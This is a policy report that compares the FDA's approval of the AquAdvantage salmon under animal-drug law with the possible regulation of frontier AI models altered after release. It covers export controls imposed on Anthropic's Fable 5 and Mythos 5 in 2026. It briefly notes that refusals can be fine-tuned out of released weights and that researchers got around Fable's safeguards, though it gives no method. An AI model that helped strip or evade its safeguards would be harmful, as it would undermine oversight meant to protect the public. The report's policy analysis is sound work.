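# The AquAdvantage salmon as a precedent for regulating modified frontier AI models

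## The salmon, the drug law and the question about AI models

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon that carries a growth-hormone gene from another species and reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. AquaBounty Technologies, a Massachusetts company, developed it to be farmed for food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and most food, approved it in November 2015. It was the first genetically engineered animal the agency had approved for people to eat. The FDA used the law on animal drugs, treating the DNA inserted into the fish as the drug.

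This approach is also of interest for AI models, because it requires approval for the alteration itself and applies an old statute to it. Companies release models that they and others continue to alter, and it is often unclear which existing law, if any, covers the altered version.

### The fish

Researchers made the founder of the line in 1989 by injecting a construct, an assembled piece of DNA, into the fertilized eggs of wild Atlantic salmon. According to the environmental assessment the FDA (2015) prepared for the approval, the construct contains the growth-hormone gene of the Chinook salmon, regulatory sequences from the Chinook and from a fish called the ocean pout, and a short synthetic linker. The important regulatory sequence is the pout's promoter. A promoter is a sequence of DNA that turns on the expression of a gene, according to FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Fact Sheet*. In the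 modified salmon, the pout's promoter turns on the growth-hormone gene instead of the antifreeze-protein gene it turns on in the pout.

An ordinary Atlantic salmon makes less growth hormone in winter, and stops feeding and growing. The engineered fish makes the hormone all year, so it keeps eating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetically Engineered Salmon*, the engineered fish reaches a market weight of 1 to 3 kilograms in 16 to 18 months, while an ordinary farmed salmon usually takes three years. It does not end up any bigger. According to AquaBounty's own analysis, it needs 25 percent less feed.

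The FDA approved the claim that significantly more of these fish than comparable salmon reach 100 grams within 2,700 degree-days, which is narrower than "grows twice as fast". A degree-day is one day at one degree Celsius, so 2,700 degree-days is 270 days in water at 10 °C. In the study behind the claim, 369 engineered fish averaged 261 grams at that point, and 306 ordinary fish averaged 72.6 grams. Of the engineered fish, 98.6 percent had passed 100 grams, compared with 4.9 percent of the ordinary fish. The difference is very large, but it concerns young fish reaching a milestone that matters to farmers, not the weight at slaughter.

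The added gene affected more than growth. In experiments the FDA reviewed, closely related salmon with an added growth-hormone gene ate 2.1 to 2.6 times as much as ordinary fish, took up 1.7 times as much oxygen in routine conditions and used up their reserves faster when starved. They also spent more time feeding when a predator was present. Most of these changes would probably make an escaped fish less likely to survive. It is less certain how far the results apply to the AquAdvantage line itself, because researchers had not tested some traits, such as temperature tolerance, in that line.

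As a further precaution, the fish for market are all female, and AquaBounty put the fertilized eggs under pressure so that they kept three sets of chromosomes instead of two. The FDA explains that this makes the fish effectively sterile.

The FDA ran its standard species tests and concluded that an AquAdvantage salmon is still an Atlantic salmon. The FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary* (2018) states that nobody can tell it from an ordinary farmed salmon by looking at it at market size. The agency therefore requires a DNA test that can detect the construct.

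### Premarket approval and the decision of 1986

Premarket approval means that nobody may sell a product until a government body has reviewed the evidence and agreed. Americans mostly encounter it in medicine. The law review article *When Food Becomes a Drug* (David, 2026) explains that food products generally need no such approval, while drugs go through a long review of safety and effectiveness, a difference that matters for the salmon. Under the statute, a new animal drug counts as unsafe until the FDA approves it for a particular use, so the burden of proof is on the company. There are a few exceptions, such as supervised research.

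Food producers must also make sure that what they sell is safe and properly labeled, and some added ingredients need approval first. But they can start selling most foods without asking anyone. So drug law keeps a product off the market until the regulator decides, even if that takes decades, whereas ordinary food law lets it stay on sale in the meantime.

The FDA regulated the salmon under an old drug statute, rather than a law about engineered animals, because the government had decided in 1986 not to seek a new statute for biotechnology. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which President Reagan approved for publication that June, set out how federal agencies would divide the work. The FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency would apply the laws they already had. A White House working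 group had reviewed those laws and concluded that for the most part they "would address regulatory needs adequately" (quoted in David). The FDA proposed no new procedures and would review products case by case, according to their intended use.

There was a sensible case for this policy. The agencies had staff, procedures and long experience with conventionally bred products, and a new product got a regulator at once, without waiting for Congress. The policy also rested on the principle, which still has many supporters, that regulators should look at what a product is and what it is for, not how it was made. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to review the field, repeats this principle in *Creating Clear Regulatory Pathways for Biotechnology* (2026).

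The salmon fits that principle awkwardly. Breeders have produced fast-growing Atlantic salmon by selection alone, and the FDA found that these fish share several traits with engineered ones, including higher metabolism, more aggression and less caution around predators. The two differed in degree, but only the engineered fish needs an animal drug application, so the method seems to matter after all. The FDA could reply that the inserted DNA is itself the product under review, and that a breeder who only selects has inserted nothing. Whether that reply is convincing probably depends on whether one cares more about the legal definition or the fish's traits.

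In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that the Framework "might not be adequate" for the particular problems of animal biotechnology, and that it was unclear which agency was responsible for what. David goes further and calls the result fragmented and ad hoc. The Framework has nonetheless lasted. *A Call for Congressional Action*, a policy brief, counts two government-wide updates since 1986 and describes both as minor, though individual agencies changed their own rules more. The agencies planned another update for December 2024 but never released it, according to JD Supra's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products*. The FDA still regulates each "intentional genomic alteration" as a new animal drug, according to NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). This is the FDA's current term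 for a deliberate change to an animal's DNA made with modern molecular methods.

### From first contact to the last farm

AquaBounty and the FDA dealt with each other over this fish for more than thirty years. The main dates:

- 1993: AquaBounty first approaches the FDA. It applies formally in 1995 and, according to AquaBounty's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, obtains exclusive rights to the construct in 1996.
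- 15 January 2009: the FDA publishes guidance for developers, stating that a construct intended to affect the structure or function of an engineered animal meets the legal definition of a drug. AquaBounty submits the last required study later that year.
- 19–20 September 2010: the FDA's Veterinary Medicine Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discusses the application at a public meeting. It finds no evidence that the construct is unsafe for the fish, and finds support for the growth claim.
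- 19 November 2015: the FDA approves the application, and records the approval five days later in FDA's *New Animal Drugs in Genetically Engineered Animals* (2015), a notice in the government's official journal.
- 8 March 2019: the FDA lifts an import alert that had kept the company's Canadian eggs out of the United States. It had approved a farm in Indiana to raise them almost a year earlier.
- 2019: a federal court in California accepts the FDA's view that the construct is a drug.
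- 5 November 2020: the same court issues an order that sends the FDA back to its environmental analysis.
- September 2024: the FDA answers that order with an amended environmental assessment of production at the company's two Canadian sites.
- 11 December 2024: AquaBounty announces that it will wind down its last working farm, at Bay Fortune on Prince Edward Island, and cull all remaining fish.

David dates the company's announcement that it would stop farming to 3 April 2024, but the announcement itself (AquaBounty, 2024) is dated 11 December. In it, the interim chief executive describes Bay Fortune as still operating and the wind-down as about to begin. The farm sales also fit the December date. AquaBounty sold the Indiana farm in July 2024, and in March 2025 it sold the Canadian farms along with the patents and other intellectual property for the salmon. The FDA therefore finished the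 court-ordered environmental work about three months before the company gave up farming. AquaBounty attributed the closure to a lack of cash.

### How people alter an AI model after release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is a very large file of numbers called weights. In the main phase of training, a computer runs the model over huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough adjustments, the model can translate, write programs or answer questions about chemistry. The salmon's developers knew the sequence of the DNA they inserted and where it sat in the genome, but for the most part nobody can identify which of a model's weights hold one of these skills.

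Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, or a software company on its own code. This changes the model's weights, sometimes all of them. Another method, low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer numbers. The modifier leaves a table of original weights *W* unchanged, trains two much smaller tables *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4 percent as many. This is about as close as AI comes to the salmon's construct, because the addition is a small insert that one can identify, copy and remove. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce a separate insert. One can subtract the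 old weights from the new, but the difference is likely to be spread over the whole model.

Fine-tuning is only one way to change what a model does once it is out:

- A developer can add safeguards. Training the model to refuse certain requests changes the weights; placing a filter in front of it does not.
- Somebody can remove safeguards. A person with a copy of the weights can often fine-tune the refusals away, and a filter that ran on the developer's servers does not travel with the copy.
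- A developer or customer can add tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code, or a program that calls the model over and over until it finishes a task. The weights stay identical to the last digit, while the system as a whole may be able to do a good deal more.
- Another developer can distill the model, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Much of the behavior carries over although nobody has copied a single weight.

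The salmon precedent fits added tools and distillation least well. The FDA's DNA test identifies the points where the insert joins the salmon's own genome, so it can distinguish an AquAdvantage fish even from an imitation with a similar construct. Comparing weights would show no change in a model that had gained tools, and no resemblance between a distilled model and its original. A regulator who defined the alteration as a change in the weights would miss both.

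It also matters who makes the change. AquaBounty kept the breeding stock, and the approved label had to state that eggs and young fish were not for resale. A model developer can keep similar control by holding the weights on its own servers. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can become a downstream modifier, a person or company that alters someone else's model. Here, a "modified model" is any model whose weights, safeguards or attached tools anyone has changed after its first release or review.

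### The question

When somebody alters a product, which law decides whether they may sell it, and who chooses that law?

Congress passed no law for approving engineered animals, and the FDA decided to regulate the salmon under the existing drug law. It worked within a policy that the White House had set in 1986. It published its reading of the statute as guidance in 2009, fourteen years after AquaBounty had formally applied, and a court agreed with that reading only after the approval. The result was a legal pathway (a statute, an agency and a procedure) for a kind of product that the statute's drafters had not considered.

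The comparison with AI models is this report's own. Neither the FDA nor the writers on the salmon cited above propose it, and no published work appears to draw it in full. The legal device might carry over to AI, but the comparison does not imply that fine-tuning is a drug or that the FDA should review chatbots. Any conclusions about AI are inferences from the documented history of the salmon.

The FDA had a trusted baseline for the salmon, which weakens the inference to AI models. People had eaten Atlantic salmon for a very long time, so the agency could treat food from the new fish as safe if its composition was "substantially equivalent" to that of ordinary Atlantic salmon. An unmodified frontier model is itself new and only partly understood, so showing that a modified version closely resembles it is much weaker evidence that the modified version is safe.

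The FDA could have regulated the salmon another way. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, petitioned the agency to treat the fish as an unsafe food additive, which would have required comprehensive toxicological studies, but the FDA kept regulating it under the drug law.

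## Why the FDA used drug law and not food law

Food & Water Watch and the FDA disagreed over categories within a single statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act defines "food", "drug" and "device" separately, and Congress added "food additive" in 1958. A company's duties depend on which definition its product meets.

### The definition of a drug

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* counts products intended to treat or prevent disease as drugs, which is how most people understand the word. The FDA relied on a much wider clause, section 321(g)(1)(C), which covers "articles (other than food)" that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" of people or other animals, even if no illness is involved.

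David traces the broad wording of the 1938 drug law to weight-loss products. The 1906 law covered only substances intended to cure, mitigate or prevent disease, so it missed dangerous or useless weight-loss products. Congress closed that gap in 1938 with language that covers far more than weight loss.

Applied to the salmon's construct, the definition works like this:

- **"Articles".** An article is simply a particular thing. The construct is a known piece of DNA that a laboratory can identify.
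- **"Other than food".** Food means what people or animals eat or drink, and the components of it. Nobody sells the construct itself as something to eat.
- **"Intended to affect the structure or any function of the body".** AquaBounty's whole claim for the construct is that it makes the salmon grow faster.

An animal drug is a "new animal drug" if experts do not generally recognize it as safe and effective for its labeled use. A new animal drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold.

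The words "other than food" are the hardest to satisfy. The construct is in every cell of the fish, including those in the fillets, and the definition of food includes components. In its 2009 reply to public comments, the FDA accepted that both drug law and food law can apply, because a live engineered animal contains the drug and may also be food. That seems a fair reading, since a growth hormone that a farmer gives cattle to produce beef is still a drug.

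### What food law would have required

If the FDA had treated the salmon as an ordinary food, AquaBounty could have sold it without the agency's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated food* provision, a food is illegal if it contains an added harmful substance that "may render it injurious to health". The FDA enforces this provision through seizures, court orders or prosecutions.

The FDA's 1992 *Statement of Policy* on new plant varieties gives the example of a potato that breeders crossed with an inedible wild relative in the 1970s. The new variety had potentially harmful levels of solanine, a natural toxin. Solanine occurs in all potatoes, but the FDA counts a substance as "added" if human intervention raised its level, so it could have used the food law provision on harmful added substances to keep the variety off the market.

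Food additives do need approval before they are sold. Since 1958, producers have had to show with reasonable certainty that an additive's intended use will do no harm. But a substance is not an additive if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe, a status that food lawyers call GRAS and that salt and vinegar have. The producer makes this judgment first and may start selling on that basis. If the FDA later disagrees, it can act against the product.

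For engineered plants, the FDA presumes that the transferred DNA is itself generally recognized as safe (GRAS), since all food from living things contains DNA. It focuses on the substance the new gene produces. If people already eat that substance at similar levels, the FDA sees little reason for a formal review.

The same reasoning could have let the salmon through with no review. Its added gene produces Chinook growth hormone, and people already eat Chinook salmon. AquaBounty could have argued that the hormone was not new to food, called it GRAS and started selling. Food & Water Watch wanted the same provision to produce the opposite result. The additive route could therefore have required a great deal or almost nothing, depending on a disputed judgment that the company would have made first. But the statute's definition of a food additive excludes new animal drugs, so the FDA ruled out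 that route when it called the construct a drug.

Developers of engineered plants can also consult the FDA before selling them, under a procedure that the agency set out in 1996 and revised in FDA (1997). Calgene was the first company to request a consultation, about its Flavr Savr tomato. The 1992 policy describes such consultation as prudent, but the law does not require it.

| Route | What the company must do before sale | Who judges safety first | What the standard covers |
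|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | Make sure the food is safe | The company | Harm to those who eat it |
| Food additive | Win approval, unless the substance is GRAS | The company on GRAS status, otherwise the FDA | Harm from the intended use |
| Engineered plant | Follow the food and additive rules; consultation is voluntary | Usually the company | As for food and additives |
| New animal drug | Win approval | The FDA | Harm to the animal, harm to those who eat it, and whether the drug works |

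Only the drug route required anyone to check the health of the fish or the claim about its growth. It also guaranteed a food-safety review before sale, which several commenters had asked the FDA to make mandatory.

### The same gene in a plant and in an animal

The 1992 policy mentions crops that are surprisingly similar to the salmon. Scientists had copied cold-protection genes from certain fish into these crops. The policy puts food from such crops under food law, but if a developer put the same gene into another fish, the FDA would treat the added gene as a new animal drug.

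The FDA used drug law because the definition of a drug covers articles that affect the structure of the body "of man or other animals". A gene that changes the structure of a tomato falls outside this definition because a tomato is not an animal. The FDA comes close to giving this reason when it explains that its processes for modified plants and animals differ "as dictated by different statutory requirements". It adds that food from either source must be safe.

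The FDA's use of drug law for the salmon is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in its 1992 policy, where the agency wrote that safety reviews should focus on the characteristics of a food rather than on the use of new methods. But the policy expressly excluded seafood, other food from animals, and new animal drugs, so the agency had not promised AquaBounty the same treatment.

The wording of the statute explains why engineered animals and plants are regulated differently better than their risks do. David accepts that animals have more complex biology and that their welfare matters in a way that a plant's does not. But plants raise more food safety concerns. Many plants make toxins, while animals farmed for food typically do not. Some engineered crops have also raised concerns about new allergens, and David reports no evidence of that problem in engineered animals. If food safety were the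 only concern, plants would probably deserve at least as much checking as animals.

### The guidance of 2009

The FDA issued guidance on engineered animals, though it could have written binding regulations. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads the law and recommends ways to comply.

The FDA published the draft guidance in September 2008 and received almost 29,000 comments in 60 days. About 28,000 were form letters or general statements, most of them opposed to any engineering of animals. The FDA considered about 60 comments substantive. Some commenters objected that an agency should set requirements through regulation rather than through guidance. The FDA answered that the statute and existing drug regulations already contained the requirements, and that the guidance only explained how they applied. On the day it adopted the final version, it rejected a petition for rules specific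 to engineered animals.

FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Regulation of Genetically Engineered Animals* (2009), the notice of the final guidance, states that the guidance binds neither the agency nor the public. FDA's *Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024), which partly replaced it, carries the same disclaimer. Developers must still follow the statute, however, and if the FDA has read it correctly, anyone who sells an unapproved construct is breaking the law.

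The FDA probably had reasons beyond legal logic for choosing drug law. In an interview with David, Larisa Rudenko, a former FDA official who worked on the policy, recalled intense opposition to genetic engineering and early reports of deformed clones. In her view, ethics and safety became mixed up because the FDA had no proper channel for ethical objections.

The order in which products arrived also mattered. In February 2009, the FDA approved its first engineered animal, a goat that produces an anticoagulant for human patients in its milk. Drug law was an obvious choice for an animal that makes a medicine. The guidance did not distinguish between that goat and an animal meant for food.

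### *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn*

Environmental and fishing groups sued the FDA over the salmon. On 19 December 2019, in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided whether the agency had any authority over engineered animals. He put off most questions about the salmon itself, including whether a "safe" drug must also be safe for the environment.

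The plaintiffs challenged the 2009 guidance directly and lost that claim because the guidance was not "final agency action", the only kind that courts could review here. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The FDA had clearly decided that a construct can be a drug, but that interpretation did not have the force of law or order these plaintiffs to do anything. The rest of the guidance, the advice to applicants, was too tentative to meet even the first condition. Chhabria could therefore review the FDA's reading of the statute only as the agency had applied it to AquaBounty.

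The FDA relied on its published interpretation for almost eleven years before a court ruled on it. A developer might have had a better chance of suing early, because a company that must comply at once or face penalties can sometimes challenge an interpretation. David doubts that many would try. Small developers lack the money and need the FDA's goodwill, and large ones may benefit from a process that keeps competitors out.

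The plaintiffs argued that no ordinary speaker would call a salmon's DNA a drug, and that Congress would not grant power over a whole technology through such a minor term. Chhabria replied that when a statute defines a term, the definition overrides ordinary usage. The Supreme Court had held in 1969 that Congress meant the definition of "drug" to be as broad as its literal language. The definition could still apply even though nobody in 1938 could have foreseen engineered animals.

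The plaintiffs also pointed out that, read literally, the definition would cover bicycles, which people ride to change their bodies. Chhabria relied on context to answer this good objection. He reasoned that exercise bikes and nail clippers do not affect the body in the way that justifies the FDA's involvement, while the construct raises the kind of public-health problem the statute addresses. The construct also does the same job as the growth-hormone treatments for animals that the FDA already regulated. The comparison with hormones is convincing, but Chhabria's reliance on context shows that even a judge who follows the literal text needs some sense of the statute's purpose to decide how far the definition extends.

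**Later statutes.** Chhabria found three later laws that assume the FDA has this authority:

- In 1988 Congress created a shorter application for generic animal drugs, and barred drugs made mainly with recombinant DNA from using it.
- In 2004 it created a conditional approval for certain animal drugs, and ruled it out for drugs that engineered animals contain or produce.
- In 2018 it waived some fees for applications that involve an intentional genomic alteration, where the altered animal is meant to produce a drug, device or biological product.

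The 2004 law is the best evidence of the three, because it refers to a drug *contained in* an engineered animal. The 1988 law would make sense even if the FDA had no power over engineered animals, since companies can also use recombinant DNA to make ordinary injectable drugs. The 2018 waiver concerns animals like the goat, not animals for food. None of the three explicitly classifies a construct as a drug.

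The plaintiffs' best precedent was *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco. As David notes, the Court did not seriously dispute that nicotine might fit the broad definition of a drug. The FDA lost because Congress had passed a series of laws specifically about tobacco that implied the agency had no power to regulate it. Chhabria found no comparable set of laws for engineered animals, and the few provisions that existed supported FDA authority.

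Judge Chhabria twice asked the plaintiffs who would regulate engineered animals if the FDA could not. They had no meaningful answer, and some of them had earlier urged the FDA to do it. He worried that a win for the plaintiffs would leave companies free to engineer animals with no real oversight. But he wrote that the FDA's authority was valid even without considering that consequence, so this concern was not the legal basis for his decision.

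David objects that the judge considered the danger of having no regulation, but not other ways to regulate or the drawbacks of using drug law. This is true of the ruling, but the objection probably applies to courts in general. A judge who finds the statute clear has little reason to compare policies, and David agrees that courts are badly placed to do so.

In *One Fish, Two Fish, Red Fish, Drugs Are Fish?*, the law firm McGuireWoods takes the decision as a sign of how far the definition reaches and predicts that the FDA will probably extend it to more animals and beyond. But the decision came from one district court, and other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

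### Cloning and intended use

David mainly objects that the FDA was inconsistent. To clone an animal, a laboratory replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with one from a cell of an existing animal. This changes practically the whole genome of the egg, a far bigger change than adding one gene. Yet in *CVM GFI #179 Use of Animal Clones and Clone Progeny* (2008), a year before the guidance on engineered animals, the FDA announced that it did not intend to regulate clones as new animal drugs. It left open whether they met the definition.

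One defense of the difference is that a clone copies an existing animal, so nothing in its genome is new. David replies that the clone should be compared with the animal the egg would otherwise have become, not the animal it copies, because the statute's test is whether something affects a body.

David's answer is quite strong as a reading of the text but weaker as an argument about risk, because farmers and regulators already know a good deal about the animal that was cloned. According to FDA's *Animal Cloning*, the agency had concluded that meat and milk from cattle, pig and goat clones are as safe as ordinary food, so it had a practical reason to leave clones alone, even if it never gave a legal one.

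David's other example is an apple engineered to contain a vaccine. It looks like food, but the FDA regulates it as a medical product because of its purpose. David argues that, by the same logic, an animal engineered to become food should count as food. On this view, the FDA relies on intended use only when that expands its authority.

This objection seems less persuasive. The statutory test is whether someone intends the article to affect the body, and a construct that speeds up growth has that purpose whatever happens to the fish later. Hormone injections for cattle are also ultimately meant to produce food.

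Two other legal scholars, Stasi and Meinhold, call the criteria in the FDA's guidance reasonable and conclude that the agency should keep using them (*When Cows Go Oink, Pigs Go Baaa, and Sheep Go Moo*, 2020).

### After *Loper Bright*

For forty years, American courts followed *Chevron* deference, a rule named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a statute was ambiguous and the responsible agency's reading was reasonable, the court accepted it, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now use their independent judgment to find the best reading.

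David thinks this makes the FDA's position more vulnerable, and that the uncertainty alone may deter investors. It affects the salmon ruling less than one might expect, because Chhabria had not relied on deference. He held that the text settled the matter and that the government had offered the best interpretation. He wrote in a footnote that the FDA's guidance probably would not earn deference because it lacks the force of law, even though Congress had authorized the agency to publish initial interpretations in that form.

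*Loper Bright* matters more for the next case. Another judge could interpret the law afresh, and the FDA could no longer rely on the argument that its reading is at least reasonable. That judge might doubt that DNA inside an animal is a separate "article". There is also a historical argument against the FDA's reading. Early drafts of the 1938 law counted devices as drugs, and members of Congress objected to calling things like therapeutic belts and ultraviolet lamps "drugs". David infers that Congress did not want the word to stray too far from its usual meaning.

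The same history can support the FDA, however. Congress gave devices their own definition and kept the words about structure and function in it. Its members disliked calling devices drugs, but they still wanted them covered.

### What an AI regulator would need

The statute already required drugs to be approved before sale, and the FDA argued only that the DNA construct met the definition of a drug. To regulate modified AI models in the same way, an agency would need a statute that requires approval before sale and defines what it covers broadly enough to include them.

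The definition of food easily covers a salmon, but food law would have left the FDA to act after the fish was on sale, so a broad definition is not enough by itself. Acting late is a bigger problem for AI, because the FDA can seize a shipment of salmon, but nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. A law that applies only after release may still punish the developer, but it probably can't undo the release.

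A duty to get approval can also fall short if the law defines too narrowly what needs approval. The drug definition covers the salmon because it depends on what an article is for, not how it is made. A statute that listed the technologies of 1938 would not have covered genetic engineering. The definition's limits can still look arbitrary, since it does not cover the same fish gene in a crop. If an AI regulator borrowed a law about medical products, a hospital's fine-tuned model might need approval while a tutoring program with the same modification would not. That could be sensible if the risks differed in the same way, but the history of regulating modified plants and animals gives no assurance that they would.

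The word "intended" would also be hard to apply to AI models. AquaBounty made one specific claim for its construct, but the developer of a general-purpose model may make almost no specific claims, or claim that the model can do almost anything. The intended use of a modified model is sometimes easier to establish, since a company that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes usually has a purpose in mind. David describes how the FDA's rules let the agency infer intent from a product's advertising, design and distribution. This would help with a company that sells a medical assistant with a disclaimer, but much less with an anonymous modifier who removes a model's refusals and posts the result without comment.

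A broad definition also has a disadvantage. The drug definition includes even laboratory mice and a glowing aquarium fish, and the FDA handles such cases through enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce a requirement that it says still applies. A definition that covered every fine-tuned model would force an AI regulator to do this on a much larger scale.

Congress can also change the law at any time. The tobacco case suggests that a detailed federal law on AI could take away authority that an agency had found in an older statute, even if that statute's wording still fits. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that tries the FDA's method has to persuade a judge that its reading of the statute is the best one.

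## Existing laws that can reach a frontier AI model

Congress has passed no law that requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, so a regulator would have to find an older statute that covers the model. Medical device law covers some models, depending on what the seller claims for them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried export control law instead, and the public lost access to one of the most capable models in the world for almost three weeks.

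### Medical devices and intended use

The statute that defines drugs also defines devices. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article that has the same kinds of purpose as a drug, such as diagnosing or treating disease, but does not work mainly through chemical action. Software can be a device, and the FDA has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. The agency must agree before riskier devices can be sold.

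Everything depends on the intended use. Suppose three companies sell products built on the same model, with identical weights:

- The first sells a general assistant that writes emails and answers questions. Some customers will ask it about a rash, and it may well answer correctly. But the company has not offered it for diagnosis, so it is not a device.
- The second sells an app that tells patients whether a mole in a photograph is likely to be cancer. That is a device, even if the company never touched the weights.
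- The third sells doctors a tool that suggests diagnoses from written records and shows the reasons for each. This could go either way. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports health professionals, provided they can check the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The exclusion does not cover tools for patients or tools that analyze medical images.

A seller can therefore turn a model into a device without modifying it, and even heavy modification doesn't necessarily make it one. The salmon's alteration, by contrast, came with a purpose, because the only claim for the construct was that it made the fish grow faster.

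The FDA applies the same test to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It does not treat a general-purpose language model as a device just because people can ask it medical questions. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorized any such device for mental health.

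In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on decision-support software. The 2022 version treated a tool that gives a doctor one specific recommendation as a medical device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a tool if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the tool meets the other conditions for exclusion from the device definition.

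The intended-use test is a reasonable way to avoid reviewing every chatbot, but it misses general assistants, even though many people ask them about their health. Bad advice is just as harmful to a patient when the company has made no medical claims. Device law also has little to do with the security risks of frontier models. A model that can find ways into a hospital's computers could harm many patients, but the test doesn't cover it because nobody sells it to diagnose or treat them.

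### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, says this announcement started the process that led to Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June.

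The order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and decide on a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models reach it and count as a "covered frontier model".
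2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access. The White House abandoned that draft after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

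Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so an agency could still use any statute that already applied to a model. The order also has no provision for a model that somebody alters after the government has tested it.

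The order separately directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws it lists apply to any model, modified or not, because they concern what the user does. But they don't let the government stop a model's release.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

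On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the company now needed a license before any foreign person could use either model. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

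The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to do security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day as the letter, objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could do the same work.

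The government described events quite differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, considered the weakness grave and described the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise said the administration had tried and failed to get the release paused.

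Commerce removed the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted all the controls. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

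*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

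### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

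Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but never this broadly.

Commerce first had to show that a model is something export law controls. The law covers "technology", which means information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit this definition best. But the letter named the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any item they were necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it can't have meant models like these.

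It is even less clear that using a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule Commerce would need to cover foreigners inside the United States, which treats a "release" of technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not go that far.

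There are two ways to defend the department's reading:

- **Distillation.** A foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, so access might amount to a release. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good analogy, but Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories copy its models by querying them, so the risk is more than theoretical.
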